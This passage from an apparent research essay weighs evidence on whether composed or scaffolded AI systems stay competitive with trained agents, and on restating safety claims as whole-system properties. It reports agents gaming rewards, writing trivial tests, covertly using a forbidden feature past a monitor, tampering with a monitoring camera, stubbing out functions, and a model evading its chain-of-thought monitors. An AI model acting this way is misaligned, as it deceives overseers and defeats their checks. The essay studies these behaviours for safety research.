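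ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. This policy does make improvement in the models easier to see. The official scores on the benchmark's semi-private games were 0.43% for GPT-5.5 (reported in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*), 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for Astra. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this changes the model and the scaffold at once. A full crossed table would also need Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games. OpenAI's own result can't be used here because it comes from the public games.

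These results show that a scaffold can make a very large difference, but they offer little support for composed systems, because the Provider Adapter doesn't divide the work into roles or give each call its own small task. It lets one model continue from its own earlier thoughts, and OpenAI says that it trains its models to work this way. Part of the 36-point gap at maximum effort may therefore be a product of training, with Astra scoring lower because it was taken out of the conditions it was trained in.

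### Many agents on the same budget

Systems of several cooperating agents are a more direct test of composition. For a fair comparison, a single agent has to get the same number of model calls. Five agents that talk for two rounds make about ten calls, which a single agent could use to answer the question ten times and take a majority vote.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. A multi-agent system beat one answer from a single agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared or reversed when the single agent could sample several answers. Multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

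One of the studies shows that the apparent gain from debate can come from collecting several answers rather than from agents working together. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a two-round debate between five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among the five agents' first answers, given before any of them had seen the others', was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation than the debate.

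Even that vote was cheaper than a fully matched rival would be, because debaters also have to read each other's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary call. With five agents, two rounds and an answer as long as the prompt, *r* is 0.5 and the total is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A fair baseline for the debate would therefore be a vote over 20 answers, not five.

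*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. A message can't contain more information about the right answer than the material its sender had. If a single agent reads all the material and uses it perfectly, passing parts of it between agents can only lose information. Real models don't use long inputs perfectly, so Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would become competitive when a single agent starts to lose track of its context, or when the team uses more computation. In their tests on questions that require several linked facts, single agents from three model families matched or beat teams that had the same number of reasoning tokens.

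This matters for factored cognition, which deliberately gives each model call only part of the material. When a question fits easily into one prompt, that restriction probably reduces performance. Composition should help most with work that is too large for one model to consider at once, or that splits into pieces that can be checked reliably.

Writing verified programs is an example of work that divides well among agents. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that splits the job into subgoals, which several agents work on while sharing what they have established. With GPT-5, giving more calls to one copy of this system was better than starting a second copy until the total reached about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked through the problem in sequence, starting a second attempt became better at about 22 calls. The difference shows that the system's structure lets it make use of many calls,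 but it doesn't by itself show which system solves more problems for the same money.

At least one study of ordinary questions favours multiple agents over a single agent. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared methods at similar budgets. Voting over repeated answers scored 68.7% at best, compared with 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents, in which layers of models read and improve on earlier answers. Voting stopped improving after about ten answers. But the best mixture used five different models, so some of its 2.7-point advantage may have come from the variety of models rather than communication between them. A vote among the same five models would help separate these effects.

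Extra structure can also fail for practical reasons. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) mentions a competition entry that scored highest with all of its extra machinery switched off.

### Rewriting Bun with 64 agents at once

Some of the most ambitious work with agents in 2026 depended on composition, although the benchmark results might suggest that it has become unimportant. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would need a year to rewrite it. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, the main work took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the account comes from someone with an interest in the project's success.

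He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. About 50 automated workflows then handled different stages of the project. In a typical workflow:

1. One agent wrote or repaired a piece of code.
2. Two other agents looked for reasons why it was wrong. They saw the changes but none of the first agent's reasoning.
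3. Another agent applied the corrections.

At the peak, 64 agents worked in parallel, and at one stage they had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. Reviewers caught mistakes in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Bun's existing tests contained about a million checks and did not depend on the programming language, so they could show whether the new version behaved like the old one. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Willison (2026) later found traces of the rewritten version in the released Claude Code, which is some outside evidence that the result was good enough to use.

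The division into writers and critics looks a lot like Drexler's role architectures. The project also meets the conditions under which composition ought to help, since it was far too large for one context and had unusually good tests. But nobody ran a single agent on the same job with the same budget, so we can't tell how much the division of labour contributed. Running an earlier model in the same workflows would have been an equally useful comparison.

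Claude also supplied much of the structure, writing many of the workflows and revising them when Sumner noticed a problem. For example, when some agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, Sumner changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject such workarounds. Astra did something similar on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize also gave it a scaffold in which it could run code. In a maze game, it built its own navigation program, then added programs for combat and for predicting enemy patrols. When a trained model designs the division of labour, it is hard to separate what the agent owes to its scaffold from what it owes to training. A fixed scaffold that people wrote in advance might then look unhelpful even though composition remains useful.

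### Measuring the bounds as well as the score

The proposals of 2022 and 2023 needed a scaffold to provide limits or readable reasons, as well as good performance. METR's most elaborate scaffold of 2024 chose the best-rated of eight actions, which may have improved its choices but did not rule out any kind of action. The Provider Adapter improved Astra's score by preserving reasoning that outside evaluators can't see, so the better-performing scaffold was also less readable to them.

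A scaffold can also usefully limit an agent without improving its performance. A spending limit, for example, may never raise a score, so a crossed experiment that records only success would make it look worthless. Researchers can avoid this by recording a second result in each of the four cells, such as the share of runs in which the agent changed a file outside its task. They should also note what enforces the limit. In the Bun project, Sumner instructed agents not to use certain commands. But for tests that could exhaust the machine, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system cap memory and processor use. A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it, so a new model may change the result even when the scaffold stays the same. Technical barriers need testing too, since agents have sometimes broken out of the isolation their developers intended.

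The same experiment can estimate the competitiveness gap:

cost of the bound = score without the restriction − score with it

The estimate is fair only if the model, tasks and budget stay the same. Astra could score about 36 points lower at maximum effort if all the information it carries from one action to the next had to be in visible notes, a rough estimate based on the ARC-AGI-3 results with the standard scaffold. But the Provider Adapter also changed how the software handles long histories, and OpenAI had trained the model to rely on its retained reasoning. A model trained to work from visible notes might lose much less.

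Anyone testing a safer scaffold on a model they did not train may get biased results, because the model may have been adapted to a different scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt the two to each other, an advantage that outsiders could hardly afford to reproduce. They can't tell from their data whether this has happened. If it has, a safer scaffold from an outside research group would start at a disadvantage unrelated to its safety features. The group could reduce the bias by training one copy of a small open model in each scaffold with the same budget, although the gap between scaffolds may be different for the strongest models.

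## Which contrary signs were visible early

Anyone choosing an alignment agenda in 2022 had to judge from published results whether composed systems would stay competitive. Listing those results by the date they became public can show what a careful reader could have known, and when. The general argument for doubting that composed systems would stay competitive was already several years old by 2022. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay had predicted that tool-like AI would lose out to agents, and Sutton had published the bitter lesson in 2019. The results below are more specific to composition.

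### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tested factored cognition on people before language models could do the work. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns. Each player left notes and code for the next, who had not seen the earlier work. The games took place in late 2018, but the ledger uses the write-up's date, 17 July 2020, as listed in *Ought*, GreaterWrong's index of forum posts.

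The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. But many problems got little work, since only 25 passed through more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay. The longest chain had 41 players and ended with a one-line bug that nobody had found. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the notes, and making the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

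By October 2019, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the organisation had switched from asking people to split up a task and do the parts to asking them to split up the job of judging experts' answers. It did so partly because interesting tasks needed enormous trees of subtasks, and partly because it wanted to use systems trained end to end wherever it could evaluate their outputs. This may be the most informative early sign, because the leading advocate of factored cognition was already willing to let end-to-end systems do the work and to keep decomposition for checking it.

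Checking also produced large trees of subquestions. A judge who could read only 650 characters questioned two experts, one of them dishonest, and each question started a new round with another judge. In a case that Ought called extreme, 22 people spent over two months on 42 subquestions and 195 assignments without reaching an answer.

A simpler experiment followed in January 2020. Ought (2020) had experts make claims about film reviews and support them with subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. It accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones:

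- precision = 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 (the share of accepted claims that were true)
- recall = 10 ÷ 24 = 0.42 (the share of true claims that the procedure accepted)

Ought chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data. Other settings gave a precision of 0.60, and the judges disagreed so much that Ought called the method brittle.

By a rough calculation, larger arguments would require judges to be more reliable on each step. If judges accept each sound step with probability *q*, independently of the others, a true claim with *n* steps passes with probability *q*ⁿ. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so a recall of 0.42 implies a *q* of about 0.81. At that rate, fewer than 2% of true claims with 20 steps would pass, and keeping recall at 0.42 would take a *q* of about 0.96. Ought expected larger trees to help because each step would be simpler, but these experiments couldn't show whether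 reliability would rise enough to offset the added steps.

None of this should have changed a reader's mind much. The participants had little practice, and language models can read ten pages in seconds and repeat a judgement easily. The results showed that passing context between human workers takes a lot of effort, but not that it would take models as much.

### What WebGPT learned from ratings

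*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that relied less on ratings of its answers than Ought's later account suggested. GPT-3 used a text browser with commands such as searching, following a link and saving a quotation. The model saw only a fresh summary at each step, so the system had some of the bounded structure that Ought wanted.

WebGPT first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues also trained a reward model on about 21,500 human comparisons between finished answers, and tried using it in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changed the browsing model according to the score of its final answer. The other left the model unchanged, generated 64 answers and kept the one with the highest score. Raters preferred the selected answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement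 learning. The best version of WebGPT therefore searched by imitating people and used the reward model's scores only to choose among its answers.

This made WebGPT a weaker contrary sign than Ought's description suggests, but it still counted. The selected answers beat those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, which imitation alone would not normally achieve, so ratings of finished work added something. Selection also means producing 64 answers for every question, whereas training takes a lot of computation once and then applies to every answer. Nakano and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped when less computation was available for each answer, so a company with many users would have had a reason to move towards training.

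### The best results for composition

The ledger needs the favourable evidence too, and some of it was strong. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described how Ought improved composed systems for Elicit:

1. Split the task into a few model calls.
2. Run them on examples with known answers.
3. Inspect the record of each call to find the part that failed.
4. Split that part further, or change its prompt or the information it receives.
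5. Repeat.

On held-out examples, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about language-processing papers. Reppert and colleagues also cited a finding that when models could answer every subquestion, they still got the main question wrong about 40% of the time. This suggested that better ways of combining answers could improve accuracy a lot.

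The same paper gave reasons to expect the advantage to shrink. The improved systems helped mostly by compensating for models' poor use of long texts, a weakness that better models might overcome. Reppert and colleagues said process supervision was ahead because language models were still weak, and they expected outcome training to "eventually crush" it on performance unless someone built scalable infrastructure. The paper compared its systems with simpler arrangements of model calls, not with agents trained on the same tasks. The developers also always had the correct answers while they revised the structure, so they were using outcomes to choose the design, which they could not have done for a thirty-year forecast.

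### Why rewarding steps in mathematics was weaker support than it seemed

Studies of process supervision in mathematics seemed encouraging for composed systems. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, process feedback led to fewer reasoning errors but needed far more human-written text. Without a reward model, training on final answers gave an error rate of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% from imitating full human solutions, and needed one to four tokens of human-provided text per problem instead of hundreds.

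In May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported a clearer advantage for judging steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems. A reward model based on GPT-4 learned to predict those labels, and scored a solution by the probability that every step was right:

solution score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

A solution with five steps at 0.95 each gets a score of 0.77. If one of those steps drops to 0.2, the solution's score falls to 0.16.

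A separate model wrote many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the step-trained reward model picked one. It picked a solution with the correct answer 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, using the large step-trained model to label the data in place of humans. Training on step labels worked better there too, at every amount of data. On recent science and mathematics exams, the large step-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained one 63.8%.

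OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described this as a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better, "at least in the math domain". The result was evidence for judging steps, but readers could already see several reasons why it was weak evidence about composed systems.

The supervised steps were lines in a solution written by a single model. Nobody divided the problem among bounded model calls or limited the information each call received. A developer could fully adopt process supervision and still build one large agent.

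Lightman and colleagues also deliberately did not use their reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. They tested only how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues had already done such training on a small scale, starting from a model that had learned to imitate human solutions. Training with a step-based reward model gave a final-answer error of 12.9%, and training with an outcome-based one gave 12.7%. Among correct answers, 3.8% and 3.4% respectively had faulty reasoning. These differences are too small to favour either method.

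Mathematics is also a favourable subject for such studies. A wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so feedback on steps and feedback on answers tend to agree. Uesato and colleagues' outcome-based reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, more often than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues warned that other fields might differ, since manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction. Lightman and colleagues' labellers could see the correct final answer and mostly labelled convincing solutions with wrong answers, so outcomes helped produce the process labels.

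Later work exposed further limits, but readers in May 2023 didn't have that evidence. Human step labels were expensive, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) called obtaining them "non-trivial". *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods that use final results instead of human step labels. Math-Shepherd, from 2023, has a model continue from a given step several times and checks how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step might score 0.75. This score measures how useful the step is for reaching the answer, and a person might still reject the reasoning.

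*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that reward models trained on individual steps usually failed to generalise to problems harder than those in the standard sets. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the outcome. It adds that a learned judge of steps can be gamed, as can a learned judge of outcomes.

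### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of thought before answering, and said that results improved with more training and more time to think. On a 2024 mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish how it scored the reasoning, so o1 couldn't settle whether process or outcome supervision works better. It was much stronger evidence about composition, because OpenAI said the model had learned to break difficult steps into simpler ones and to correct its mistakes, and designers had previously used separate model calls for both.

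In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported success with outcome rewards and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was right. Automated labels were unsatisfactory, and human labels did not scale. Using a process reward model also led to reward hacking, and retraining the model took extra resources. DeepSeek still found these models useful for ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested, but not worth the extra resources in large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper gave no measurements for these attempts and cautioned that their failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

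### The ledger

Some entries are admissions or predictions, not experiments. Ought and a commenter on its post both expected pressure to train end to end. Conjecture conceded that its path was slower, and included a footnote on AlphaZero and Deep Blue. These statements are useful because the people who made them had reasons to hope otherwise, but they contain no new measurements.

| Public from | Entry | Direction | Main reason to discount it |
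|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Ought moves from splitting work to splitting evaluation | Against | Evaluation still used decomposition |
| January 2020 | Ought finds stepwise judging of arguments brittle | Mildly against | Small study with human judges |
| July 2020 | Goldhaber and Evans report 4 of 40 problems solved | Mildly against | Inexperienced players, no solo comparison |
| December 2021 | Nakano and colleagues improve answers using ratings of results | Against | Selection helped more than reinforcement learning |
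| April 2022 | Ought and a commenter expect pressure to train end to end | Against | Prediction, not a result |
| November 2022 | Uesato and colleagues find fewer reasoning errors with process feedback | Mixed | Outcome labels gave similar answers for less |
| January 2023 | Reppert and colleagues improve three tasks by decomposition | For | No trained agent to compare with |
| February 2023 | Conjecture concedes that its path is slower | Against | Repeats an older argument |
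| May 2023 | Lightman and colleagues find step labels better for choosing solutions | Mildly for | One model wrote each solution |
| March 2024 | METR measures a larger gain from training than from scaffolds | Against | Only one order of improvements tested |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 learns to reason through reinforcement learning | Strongly against | Scoring method unpublished |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 succeeds with outcomes and drops step judges | Strongly against | Mostly easily checked tasks |

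### How far each sign should move a forecast

To use the ledger, a reader needs a claim specific enough to turn out false, such as "in five years, composed systems will do most high-stakes AI work". Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A new sign changes them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(sign if the claim is true) ÷ P(sign if the claim is false)

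Suppose someone is 60% confident in a claim, which is odds of 1.5, and then sees three contrary signs. Each sign is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so each halves the odds. If the signs are independent, the odds fall to 1.5 ÷ 8 = 0.1875, a probability of 16%. If two of them share a cause and should count as one, the odds fall only to 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375, or 27%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what anyone should have believed in 2023.

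Several entries share causes. Conjecture's footnote, Ought's remarks about the history of machine learning, and the bitter lesson all draw partly on the same successes in games and vision. Ought's experiments came from one organisation and relied on human workers. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 came from different companies, but both showed their largest gains on problems whose answers are easy to check.

Most signs should also lower the odds by less than half. Relay players would probably have struggled whether or not composed AI had a future. If the probability of their poor result was 80% with such a future and 90% without one, the result would lower a 60% estimate only to about 57%. Favourable signs go into the same calculation. If Reppert and colleagues' results raised the odds by half, the 27% in the example would become 36%.

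### Setting warning signs in advance

A research group can also use the ledger to decide what to watch for next time. A useful warning sign has a threshold and a response that the group writes down before the evidence arrives, and a named person who checks it, perhaps every six months. The thresholds below are examples that a group would need to adapt.

| Sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
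| Developers train through the scaffold | Two leading developers say they train their main agent on whole tasks in the scaffold they sell | Repeat the substitution test, starting with training pressure |
| Step labels come from outcomes | More than half of a sample of new papers on step supervision derive labels this way | Stop counting such results as support for human-judged steps |
| Structure adds less to newer models | At equal cost, the gain from composition halves between model generations on two sets of tasks | Reassess competitiveness |
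| Advocates replace composed parts | One advocate publicly switches to an end-to-end model because it performs better | Ask what the remaining structure protects |
| Composition wins on work with late results | Two independent groups find a lead of at least five points over the best trained agent at equal cost | Raise confidence in composition |

A research demonstration or software framework should not be enough to meet the threshold for training through the scaffold, because neither shows that the most important agents depend on such training. A published training method or system card would be better evidence.

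Thresholds will produce false alarms. Suppose that a shift is under way in one year out of five, and that a sign appears in 80% of those years and 20% of the others. Over 100 years, the sign would produce 16 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so an alarm would be right half the time. Requiring two independent signs of this quality would make alarms right 80% of the time but miss 36% of the shifts. A group might therefore start a small review after one sign and require two before moving staff or money. WebGPT would have justified a review in 2021, but someone who abandoned composition because of it would have read too much into an experiment in which reinforcement learning came second.

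Hindsight bias is harder to correct for. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and anyone compiling this ledger in 2026 will more easily notice old papers that seem to point towards trained agents. Testing the warning signs against the same history has this problem too, since the person choosing the thresholds already knows which ones would have worked. A fairer procedure is to search equally hard for favourable and contrary results, and to have someone who hasn't followed the field read the older papers and forecast what came next.

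In March 2023, Roger and a commenter on his post made sharply different forecasts of how common open agencies would be. They may have meant somewhat different things by the term, but informed people could still read the evidence in opposite ways. Someone who bet on composition that spring had missed some warnings but was not being foolish. By the end of January 2025, anyone making the same bet needed a specific reason to think the results from o1 and DeepSeek-R1 would not carry over to their work.

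## Stating safety claims as properties of the whole system

Many premises that fail the substitution test were ways of achieving a further aim. Ought, for example, wanted people to judge each component so that no component would gain by gaming the final result, and that aim still makes sense for an agent with no separate components. Researchers can often save part of an agenda by stating the aim itself as a system property, meaning a property of the whole system's behaviour or information flow that people can test regardless of how the system was built.

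### Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

Safety engineers had reasons for this approach long before language models. Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at MIT, has argued since the 1990s that serious accidents rarely come from one broken part and more often come from several parts interacting in ways nobody intended. The industrial automation magazine *Control* quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) calls safety "a system property, not a component property", as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014).

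The four-step literature review could fail in this way. Suppose the search step returns abstracts, as designed, and the screening step sensibly drops any study that doesn't state the dose. If most abstracts leave out the dose, the system discards most of the good trials and reports that it found no evidence of harm. Someone who tested each step against its instructions would find no fault. A system can also be safe when one of its steps is unreliable. If the search step crashes every day but shows an error message, and the user runs it again, nobody gets hurt.

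Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, and safety as the absence of losses. It also separates a system's goals from its constraints, which limit how the system may reach those goals. For the iron question, the goal is a useful answer, and one constraint might be that the report never omits a serious known side effect. That constraint applies equally to the composed review and the trained agent.

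### Claim, argument and evidence

Car makers, healthcare providers and the people responsible for high-rise buildings already make such claims in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which shows that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, argument, evidence and scope. It requires the main claim to be about outcomes, not only about whether a design follows a standard or was tested with the best available methods. "The system consists of small, bounded model calls" can therefore be evidence in a safety case, but not its main claim.

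A small safety case for the iron review might look like this:

- *Claim.* Pharmacists who use the tool miss serious known side effects no more often than pharmacists who read the trials themselves.
- *Scope.* Adult patients, trials published in English, one named model in one named scaffold, and a pharmacist who reads every report.
- *Evidence.* Results on 300 questions for which experts had already listed the known side effects, and a trial with working pharmacists.
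- *Argument.* Why the 300 questions resemble the ones patients ask, and why an omission in the report is the main way the tool could do harm.

A reviewer can disagree with any part of this. If the company replaces the model, the evidence no longer matches the scope, and someone has to repeat the tests.

### How to rewrite an architectural claim

The rewriting procedure has four steps:

1. Name the harm, as a loss that somebody would suffer.
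2. Name what the architecture was supposed to prevent. It helps to ask how the harm would come about if the structure were missing.
3. State this as a condition on the whole system that a tester can check, in words that don't mention the architecture.
4. Choose a measure, and write down which result would count as a failure before collecting any data.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong, because one feature may have prevented several problems. Ought's separate components were supposed to remove the incentive to game results, let reviewers find the step that went wrong, and make it harder to conceal knowledge. Each of these needs its own condition, and a researcher who writes a condition for only one drops the other two, perhaps without noticing.

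Researchers can check their wording by applying the substitution test again. "Every component has a clear role" still describes the architecture, because it makes no sense for an agent without components. "A reviewer can find the cause of a wrong answer within an hour" applies to both designs, and either could fail it.

### "Steps are supervised"

The harm here is that people act on bad work that scored well. Supervising steps was supposed to prevent training from favouring an early step for setting up an undeserved reward later. The rewritten condition is that training doesn't reward any step for its later consequences unless an overseer foresaw and approved of them.

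Supervising the steps does not meet this condition by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, gave the same step-by-step feedback to two groups of agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught one group to game the final score anyway. The other group learned through a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), and did not. For an agent that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, MONA works as follows:

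1. The agent writes the tests.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, scores how useful the tests look for the rest of the job, without seeing what the agent does next. This is the non-myopic approval.
3. Training adjusts how the agent writes tests by that score, plus any immediate reward for the step. How well the program later does has no effect on this adjustment, which makes the optimisation myopic, or short-sighted.
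4. The agent writes the program, which earns a separate score.

The two methods give a step different scores to maximise:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

Suppose the overseer checks whether tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The program that follows earns 0.5 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the totals are 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so training pushes the agent towards trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so training gives the agent no reason to move towards trivial ones, even though the overseer misses the difference.

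Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with a small Gemini model. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored high in training but did badly on separate, higher-quality tests, where MONA's agents did better despite scoring lower in training. They handicapped the model at the start with a prompt describing it as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at the task for training to improve it much.

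In another experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. By design, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and agents trained with either method soon avoided nearly all penalties. But the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than they could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, those agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores did not change.

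The remaining experiment used a simple grid game in which the agent could tamper with the camera monitoring its work. Agents that planned only one move ahead and relied on approval for the rest did not tamper. Agents tampered more often the further ahead they optimised. When approval was unreliable, the agents did worse at the task and needed a longer horizon to do it well.

The most useful result for anyone who reads "steps are supervised" in a research paper is that gaming can return when approval is based on outcomes. In the loan task, it returned when the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result to score the rewritten application. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues exclude Math-Shepherd and other methods that derive step scores from final answers. Even approval based on forecasts can bring the problem back. If a prediction market supplied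 the approval, traders might foresee that a trick would work and give the step a high score without telling anyone why.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit within one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee its absence, since the model may have learned it elsewhere. Both experiments with language models had only two steps, so they are weak evidence about agents that take hundreds.

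The method also probably reduces performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They advise against using MONA for today's systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. The rewritten claim no longer depends on composed systems, but it still depends on developers giving up some outcome training, which creates a competitiveness gap of its own.

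People with access to the training code can check the claim by looking for any path from a later result to an earlier step's score, and a single such path would be a failure. Outsiders can reuse the test from the loan experiment by changing one detail that shouldn't matter and measuring whether the agent's decisions change more than they do between identical runs.

### "Plans are written in English"

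Herd, Lanham and Roger all hoped that readable text would let people stop a harmful plan before an agent carried it out. The text helps only if a reader can tell from it what the agent will do. The rewritten claim is therefore about monitorability, meaning that a monitor given an agent's reasoning and actions detects a stated share of misbehaviour at a stated rate of false alarms.

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gave two reasons to expect this to work. A model may *need* to write out its reasoning because the task is too hard without it, or it may *tend* to do so even when it doesn't need to. A safety claim is better based on the need, because the tendency can disappear. The need comes from the same limit on serial steps that Roger relied on. In a Transformer,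 the network design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

Besides warning that the text is an incomplete record, the paper noted that some harmful actions need little reasoning. It also listed ways that developers could lose monitorability:

- Much more reinforcement learning on outcomes could let the text drift away from readable English.
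- Direct rewards for how the reasoning looks could make it a less faithful record.
- Rewards for attractive final answers could affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both.
- New network designs could let models reason at length in hidden numbers.

The second item conflicts with the previous claim, since process supervision may make the written steps less informative. According to the paper, a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. A research group that has rewritten both claims should therefore measure both whenever it changes its training.

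Researchers soon proposed ways to measure parts of the property with little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model grade reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains what a reader would need to reach the same answer). Leading models of the time scored well. These grades can show a decline between models, but they don't measure how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.

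OpenAI measures that more directly, with three monitors that see different things. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card for GPT-6 Astra, describes them. One sees only the reasoning, another only the actions, and a third sees both. Comparing them shows how much the reasoning adds:

value of the text = share caught with reasoning and actions − share caught with actions alone

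If this difference reached zero, "plans are written in English" could still be true and would no longer be protecting anyone.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decrease was substantial, and even the monitor that sees everything did significantly worse for most output lengths. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

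Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about the reasoning itself in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI had earlier treated the lack of such control as reassuring, but there is now much less of it to be reassured by.

Astra still writes its reasoning in language that people can read. A reviewer who checked only the architectural claim would have found no difference between Sol and Astra, and only measuring the property revealed the change. This is probably the best argument for rewriting such claims as properties of the whole system.

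The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI attributes it to greater capability and denies that it came from changes to the network or from direct pressure on the reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody intended this. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability can't explain all of the decline, because it is larger than earlier trends predicted. It cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that Astra can do mathematics problems that take a human about 30 minutes without writing any reasoning, while the commentary would have predicted five to nine minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

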